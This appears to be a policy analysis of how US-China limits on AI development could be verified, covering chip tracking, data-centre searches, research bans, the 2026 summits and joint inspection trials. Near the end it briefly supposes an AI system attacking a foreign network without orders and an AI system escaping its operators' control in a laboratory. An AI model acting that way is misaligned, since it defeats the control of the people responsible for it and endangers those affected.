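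The figure of 15 per cent reflects how far the search had gone more than how much anyone can find. Epoch AI began with 13 of the largest data centres in the United States. By September 2026, its *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute. This progress came mostly from public sources, without the access an agreement would provide.

The search has been much slower in China. Only three of the 86 sites are Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources, not to where companies are building. Epoch AI expects to miss some data centres even in the United States. It warned, in a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that many sites smaller than 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing. Satellite software can recognise a site of 10 megawatts, so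 the difficulty with a 100-megawatt site is knowing where to look.

Ownership is easier to trace because it is concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chinese inspectors checking an American declaration could start with these five companies' accounts.

American inspectors in China would have to deal with a large black market. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The central estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power at the time. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of that.

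The gap between the low and high estimates is 1.3 million H100s, enough for 130 sites with 10,000 each. Many of these chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres that China would be willing to declare. But while the estimates differ this much, investigators can't use them to show that no chips are missing.

Records are better for finding particular purchases. C4ADS (2026), which researches illicit networks, used sources including Chinese government records to identify 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought inside larger contracts. Trade statistics can also help investigators find trade routes to examine. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. This gap does not prove that anyone smuggled chips.

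### Power records, inspections and witnesses

Electricity companies could help narrow a search, since AI chips draw power steadily day and night while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But other industries also run around the clock. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit aluminium smelters, for example, to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre. The number of sites to check also rises quickly if the search includes smaller data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. A foreign government would need the host country's cooperation to see the electricity records.

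Several weak clues can be useful together. Suppose satellite software has flagged 1,000 innocent buildings and one hidden data centre, and power records then rule out all but 50 of the innocent ones. The draft agreement allows 20 short-notice "challenge" inspections a year in each country. If inspectors chose 20 buildings at random, their chance of reaching the hidden site would be 2 per cent using the original list and 39 per cent using the shorter one.

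The inspected government would have 24 hours to grant access, during which officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. However, a challenge inspection would need the consensus of the agreement's executive council, which would begin with only two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which this part of the draft is modelled, does not give the inspected country a veto.

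The people who build and run a secret site might reveal it. The draft would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers, let them report anonymously, and offer asylum to them and their families. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to come forward because governments would sign this agreement only if fear of advanced AI were already widespread, including among people working on secret projects.

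Suppose each person on a project has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 300 people, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 78 per cent. With 20 people, it is about 10 per cent. Assuming independence overstates these chances, because a police state can frighten everyone at once. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for years even though it had tens of thousands of staff.

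Governments would combine such reports with intercepted communications, financial records and information from their own spies. If three methods each had a one-in-five chance of finding a hidden site and failed independently, the chance that at least one would find it would be 49 per cent. Finding nothing would then raise A's confidence from 50 to 66 per cent, enough for A to sign. The chance of finding a site would be lower if the methods shared a weakness, for example if they all depended on records that the same government controlled.

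### Limits on research are harder to check

Besides limiting chips, the draft agreement bans research that would make AI more capable or chips harder to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Aaron Scher, June 2026) lists 28 mechanisms governments might use to check compliance with such a ban. Eight concern covert projects, 12 concern organisations that have declared themselves, five concern declared chips, and three aim to stop dangerous knowledge or models from spreading.

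A research project needs far fewer chips than a large training run. Scher cites a study of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024. It found that developers had worked out about half of the innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The draft agreement would let anyone keep twice that amount outside a monitored facility. Much of this research could therefore continue elsewhere even if inspectors found every site the agreement covered.

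However, new methods often matter only if they work at a large scale, and many that succeed in small experiments fail at that scale. Someone who developed a banned method on a few chips would still need a large cluster to train a powerful model with it. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for methods that were unknown before the ban. An automated reviewer could report only the suspicious parts, so that human inspectors would not see the rest. But code review would not catch a government that used a banned method on a large hidden cluster, so checking the research ban depends partly on finding hidden chips.

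Finding hidden chips depends in turn on the research ban. Scher informally estimates that making the research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, then even at 10 per cent, the number of chips a project needs would take about 21 years to fall from 10,000 to 1,000, instead of two. Satellites would therefore stay useful for much longer. But the threat of prison would not deter researchers whose own government had ordered the work, so the estimate is more plausible for companies and universities than for a secret state project.

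For now, there are few enough AI researchers to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. Fifty people could interview them all once a year if each interviewer saw 100. A researcher's home government might supervise the interview to prevent misconduct, but this could also discourage the researcher from admitting anything. Tracking where these people work might reveal more, because a secret project would have to take some of them away from their known jobs. Governments could also pay them to do permitted work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists.

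Declared organisations would be easier to check. They could register research plans in advance, which would make it harder to pass off a violation as a misunderstanding. Inspectors could work there full time, as Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at every American nuclear power plant. A sudden, unexplained improvement in a company's models would also be a reason to investigate, but it would not prove a violation, because nobody can yet reliably predict how much a given change in training will improve a model.

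Scher does not try to specify which research an agreement should ban. That makes the mechanisms easier to discuss but leaves out one of the main difficulties, because inspectors can't judge a research plan until governments agree on what is banned. A single study can make models cheaper to run, which a company may want for ordinary reasons, and also make a banned model easier to train. Governments could also abuse the monitoring to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

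Secret AI projects would be even harder to find if AI systems could do the research themselves. Such a project now needs both chips and experts, and the experts may talk or their colleagues may notice their absence. If AI could do the experts' work, a government would need only the chips. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence the most effective means of finding covert projects, but both would then be less useful, and other governments would have to rely more on finding the data centres.

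### Koonin's case that AI development cannot be verified

The physicist Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, thinks that efforts to verify limits on AI development will fail. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he ranks technologies by how easily outsiders can detect them. Nuclear weapons are the easiest to detect because they require scarce materials and large industrial plants. Biological weapons are harder, but companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and a country planning an attack might reveal it by vaccinating its own population. He thinks AI leaves no comparable trace.

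Koonin points out that a data centre used for advertising or weather forecasts contains much the same equipment as one used to train AI. The chips are on sale, the main methods are public, and anyone can copy a model's weights in seconds. He writes that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" for a determined developer. He expects the resulting doubt to favour closed governments, since democracies would comply in full view, while an authoritarian government could treat compliance as optional because nobody could check it.

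He is largely right about small projects, but his argument is much weaker for the largest training runs. An outsider can see that a big data centre exists, even if they don't know what it is computing. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes such sites as costly to conceal. Inspectors can then ask for access, and meters on the chips can help distinguish training from other work. A cloud account also leaves a record with the company that provides it. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would require cloud companies to check who their customers are.

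The strongest argument against Koonin is that chip supply chains have the kind of physical bottleneck he says AI lacks. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the special packaging that AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-speed memory these chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory could not make frontier chips in the next few years. Authorities could therefore track each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre and halt production if tracking failed.

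This reply doesn't apply to chips already sold, to research on a few chips, or to models whose weights anyone can download. It also depends on access to every important factory, including those in China. Koonin's point about closed governments is therefore still serious, as suggested by the fact that only three of Epoch AI's 86 sites are in China. Inspection could narrow this difference between open and closed countries, but only if China agreed to it.

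Koonin would instead pursue narrower agreements, for example against using AI to design biological weapons or to attack the systems that control nuclear weapons. He considers these easier to verify. But using an existing model to design a pathogen may take far less computing than training a new model, and would leave less for an inspector to find. Koonin's biological example is partly checkable because of a later step, ordering DNA, but an AI attack on nuclear command systems has no obvious equivalent. Such agreements may be easier to reach because governments give up less, but that doesn't make them easier to verify.

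### Why tracking would have to start early

If authorities tracked every new chip, the supply to hidden sites would stop, and investigators would mainly have to find chips sold before tracking began. The longer governments wait, the more of those chips there will be. For example, if 5 per cent of the world's chips are unrecorded when tracking begins, a total of 20 million chips would leave 1 million to find. If the total doubled twice before tracking began, there would be 4 million to find.

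Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on their number, not their share of the world's total. They therefore disagree with people who expect old chips to matter less over time because new ones will soon far outnumber them. A million hidden chips could train the same model whether the rest of the world had 20 million or 200 million.

They recommend that governments begin tracking domestic sites with more than 1,000 H100s before any agreement takes effect, and use intelligence to estimate what other countries have. In 2025 they thought that large, secret, state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build them as they realized how much AI mattered to their power. Most owners of large sites now have little reason to hide them from investigators. Once treaty talks began, a government planning to cheat would have a reason to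 hide chips before the first count.

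## Is doubt what keeps the United States and China from limiting AI?

The United States and China have not started treaty talks. During 2026 they agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither agreed to limit what its companies build. According to Keohane's theory, each government would accept limits if it could trust the other to keep them. Theorists who focus on incentives would expect at least one government to refuse limits even if inspectors could verify compliance perfectly.

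### Three summits in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), they agreed in Beijing to a new round of talks on AI safety. Shortly before the Washington summit, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue through which each side could notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent's aim, as quoted in War on the Rocks, was to move "from opaque to more transparency", which is close to Keohane's remedy.

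The two governments described the results of the Washington summit differently. In a fact sheet released on 25 September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet again by November, and a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also claimed China had agreed to use "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The Chinese government emphasized principles in its account of the leaders' meeting, saying that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and that AI had to stay under human control.

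Neither country seems to dispute the channel itself. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Chinese opinion article by Gilad Abiri, lists it among the things both countries agreed to, though it calls the talks the China-US AI Dialogue. A more important difference is that the Chinese government spoke of preventing misuse together, while the White House announced only an exchange of views and a way to send messages.

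Bessent gave some details in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide" and made no commitment to slow AI development.

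Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and repeated that AI must always remain under human control, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The governments scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

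### What each side would have to see

None of these commitments came with a way to check it, and some would be much harder to check than others:

| Commitment | What the other side would need to find out | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Hold regular talks | Whether officials attend | Nothing further |
| Report serious AI incidents | Whether any serious incident went unreported | An agreed definition and a separate source of information about incidents |
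| Exchange testing methods | Whether companies really use the methods described | Test records, or repeating the tests on the same model |
| Jointly prevent misuse | Whether each government acts against misuse at home | An agreed list of misuses and records of enforcement |
| Keep humans involved in military decisions | Who or what made a decision inside a command system | Access to some of the most secret systems a government has |

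Neither government has published the definition that the incident channel depends on, and Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. It is also unclear from public statements who would staff the channel and what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

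Even with a good definition, silence would be hard to interpret. Suppose Washington is 50 per cent confident that Beijing would report a serious incident, and China has a 30 per cent chance of having one in any given year. After a year without an alert, Washington's confidence should fall to 41 per cent, and after three years to about 26 per cent, even if China had nothing to report. A single alert about an incident that Washington could not have discovered for itself would greatly raise its confidence. The two governments could create more chances for such alerts by setting the threshold low enough that each normally has several incidents a year to report. But a government could still report the minor incidents faithfully and hide the worst ones.

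Exchanging testing methods would be easier to check, because both sides could run the same tests on a model whose weights are public and compare the results. Matching results would not show that companies test their own models that way. An executive order that Trump signed in June lets American developers choose whether to submit their most powerful models for government review, so the US government cannot yet promise that every leading American model will be tested before release. Abiri proposes that the dialogue turn next to what developers must do before releasing a system. Agreed requirements would at least give each government something specific to ask the other about.

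### A human in the loop, seen from outside

The Shenzhen understanding is an unusually clear case of quality uncertainty. A satellite can record a missile launch, but not whether an officer weighed the decision or merely approved what software recommended. Inspectors could visit a command post and watch officers approve every order by hand, but after they left, the operators could change a setting and let the software approve orders itself. To rule this out, inspectors would need lasting access to the command system, and a rival with that access could learn how to defeat the system. This is a severe form of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

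The promise is also vague. Bessent spoke of both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which are different standards. A ship's automatic defence against an incoming missile might break a rule about any military decision but not a rule about major actions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much a person must do to count as involved.

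Even a government that makes the promise sincerely might not keep it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. He added that China's armed forces want to use AI to decide faster than their opponents. The United States has similar ambitions. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), its secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Neither fact shows bad faith, since an autonomous drone can still wait for a person's order to fire. But both armed forces gain from speed, and waiting for human approval slows them down.

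Xi would lose little face by breaking the specific promise that Bessent described, because he has not made it publicly. Trump's commitment is also personal, and he has two years left in office. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

However, this is not yet adverse selection. Committed and uncommitted governments would both accept the understanding, because neither gives anything up by accepting it. Nobody leaves the talks, but because of the doubt, neither side can rely much on what the other has told it.

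The understanding may still hold, because both governments have their own reasons to want people in charge. In 2024 they agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, a commitment that is just as hard to verify. A leader gains little by letting software start a nuclear war. The temptation to let software decide is stronger in conventional fighting, where a few seconds may determine who hits first and each side may automate because it suspects the other already has.

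### Do the leaders want limits?

If doubt keeps leaders from agreeing to limit AI development itself, they would probably say that they want limits but expect the other side to cheat. Leaders who don't want limits would probably object to the limits themselves, whether or not anyone could verify them.

Trump has mostly objected to the limits themselves. On 29 September, four days after the White House announced the dialogue, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. According to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, he said cooperation would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. He said the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and he wanted "to keep it that way". If a government values its lead this highly, verification does not help. In the invented treaty, A gained 4 when B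 complied. If A instead lost 1 when both sides complied, because its lead would narrow, it would refuse to sign however good the inspectors were.

Trump was more open to regulation in November. After the Shenzhen summit he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. But he ruled out rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value", and at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in the same city he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He was weighing the expense of regulation and did not mention the risk that China might break the rules.

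Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, rejected a moratorium in September because "we'll lose the race to China". This argument is harder to classify because we can't tell from it whether Johnson would accept a pause that China demonstrably kept too. It is a good argument against stopping alone, and someone who expected China to cheat would make it.

Bessent's statements also partly fit both explanations. His call for transparency is consistent with doubt. But on 20 November he said that the United States "must stay ahead", and that leading American laboratories were the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports his assurance that the military understanding would not affect the competition. His wish for a lead thus rests partly on mistrust, but inspectors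 could do little about this kind of mistrust, because a verified cap on new training runs would not stop anyone who already had a model capable of cyberattacks from using it.

There is less evidence from China, as one would expect from a closed government. Xi has repeatedly called for human control and better communication, but in Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting he neither proposed a limit on training nor suggested that Washington would break one. China's latest five-year plan, quoted in War on the Rocks, calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. China can call for human control of AI without limiting its pursuit of that goal.

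China's sharpest complaints in November concerned open US actions. On 12 November the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports. A few days later the United States tightened those restrictions, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, as Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures. Inspections could not have reassured Beijing, because the United States had already published the measure in full.

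### The chip rule of 16 November

The new American rule closes a gap in the export controls. Chinese companies that cannot buy the most advanced chips could still rent them in data centres abroad. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies headquartered in China access to more computing than about 760 H100s provide, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials fear that buyers will pass chips on to China.

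Officials filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, credits the text to Bessent's Treasury Department and the National Security Council in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). China was therefore negotiating about AI safety with Bessent just after his department had helped to restrict Chinese access to AI chips.

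The rule is consistent with either explanation. A government that doubted China's promises would want to limit China's computing without relying on them, and so would one that only wanted to stay ahead. But if doubt were the main reason, one might expect Washington to offer to relax the controls in return for inspections, and the Bureau made no such offer when it announced the rule.

The rule also affects how well an agreement could be verified later. Exporters must keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including whether those customers have Chinese owners. These records could reveal rented computing at sites far too small for satellites to recognise, but they cover only American technology. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it may still buy from Nvidia under licence, because it was trying to develop its own. As Chinese companies do more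 of their computing at home on Chinese chips, American export records will cover less of it, and an agreement would depend more on access to Chinese factories.

### What the public record can settle

Taken at face value, these statements suggest that the obstacle is unwillingness rather than doubt, at least on the American side. None of the officials said they wanted a limit but rejected it because the other country would probably cheat. The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a similar judgement in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). She thinks both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that strong joint action is very difficult because both have declared how much AI matters to their competition.

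Politicians' public explanations may leave out doubts about verification, because they are meant for voters, who may care more about jobs and winning than about the chance of detecting cheating. And as Fearon argued about arms talks in general, governments that think an agreement is unenforceable have no reason to negotiate seriously. Officials who assume that nobody can verify a cap on AI training may never consider whether they would want one, so their doubt would look like lack of interest.

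Only an offer to accept inspections would show whether doubt is what keeps the two governments from limiting AI. If Beijing offered to open its largest data centres to inspectors in return for a cap, and Washington still refused, doubt could hardly be the reason. Neither government made such an offer in the 2026 announcements.

Preferences can also change faster than verification equipment can be built. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, 55 per cent of Americans thought it would be good to slow AI development. A serious accident might persuade leaders too, and they would then want limits before they could check compliance. Doubt could therefore become the main obstacle within weeks, even if it is not now.

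### How far talking helps

War on the Rocks argues that the dialogue and the channel should be judged as confidence-building measures, by whether they help prevent dangerous misunderstandings. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. Its successors were also used for newer threats. In 2013 American and Russian crisis centres began handling cyber incidents, and in 2016 President Obama used the link to warn President Putin about interference in the American election.

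This case is strongest for accidents. If an American AI system attacked a Chinese network without orders, Washington would badly want Beijing to believe it was an accident. Beijing would want to know whether it was, because retaliating by mistake would hurt both. A message alone could not prove it, since a government that had ordered the attack would send the same one. But the message could include technical details that Chinese engineers could check against what they saw on their own network, and it could help them stop the attack. Washington would be in much the same position as Schelling's government in a crisis, which is anxious to authenticate certain facts.

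The two armed forces already have arrangements of this kind for ships and aircraft. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, officers met in Shanghai to review how both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The officers have evidence to review because both crews witness an encounter and can compare their accounts. If an AI system escapes its operators' control inside one country's laboratory, there may be no foreign witness.

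Talk is much weaker evidence of commitment, because low-stakes steps like it reveal little in Kydd's model. Confidence-building measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European arrangement for military transparency. War on the Rocks concedes that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself, but points out that a departure from an agreed practice can be an early warning.

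The former American officials whom Chow interviewed value AI safety talks for another reason, which is that they expect the talks to give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That gives Washington a reason to attend, but it also gives Beijing a reason to reveal little. Both sides would share useful information more readily if they began with something neither wanted to hide, such as how well a seal or a power meter works.

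### Building the tools before the treaty

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, from July 2026, proposes building verification tools before any agreement exists. Governments usually agree on a limit first and then argue about how to check it. Building the tools first would let work begin before the United States or China wants a limit. Several of the tools need two to five years of work, so if leaders decided they wanted a limit after an accident and the tools weren't ready, they would have to choose between an unverified promise and a long wait. Schelling recommended spare inspection capacity for much the same reason.

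If one country developed verification equipment alone, the other would have to trust a device it had not built. Joint trials would let engineers from both countries try to break the same device. They could also stage violations and count how many the inspectors missed, which is impossible with real violations.

Suppose Chinese engineers prepare 40 test cases at an isolated data centre, half of them honest and half containing a hidden training run. If American inspectors find 16 of the 20 hidden runs, the best estimate of their detection rate is 80 per cent, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent. Even 56 per cent is above the one-half that deterred cheating in the invented treaty when the penalty was 6. The honest cases matter just as much, because wrongly flagging 13 per cent of honest sites would be about enough to drive a committed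 government out of that treaty. Inspectors with that error rate would still have a 6 per cent chance of wrongly flagging none of the 20 honest cases, so the two sides would need more cases to rule out such a high rate of false alarms.

The trials would also show what each government can deliver and how it behaves, which summit statements cannot. If an American agency needed three months to persuade a company to open one data centre, both governments would learn that an American promise of access within 24 hours was unreliable. Inspectors would see whether their hosts kept to the agreed procedure, and the hosts would see whether inspectors tried to collect more information than it allowed.

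The trials would reveal less about intentions. A government that planned to cheat might join in order to study the equipment's weaknesses, and it could comply fully while nothing was at stake. It would also know that a staged violation with 1,000 chips is easier to find than a real one in an unknown building, so successful trials might not worry it much. Each side could make the equipment's weaknesses harder to study by keeping some of its tests secret. A trial in China that used the most advanced American chips would also probably need a licence under American export controls, though using older chips or a site in a third country might avoid this.

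The best precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States put off ratifying it, partly because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately and suspected that some had exceeded the limit. In the 1988 experiment, each country let the other's scientists set up instruments at its test site and measure an explosion there. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December, 16 years after they signed it. But both governments already had a limit they were willing to accept before the experiment.
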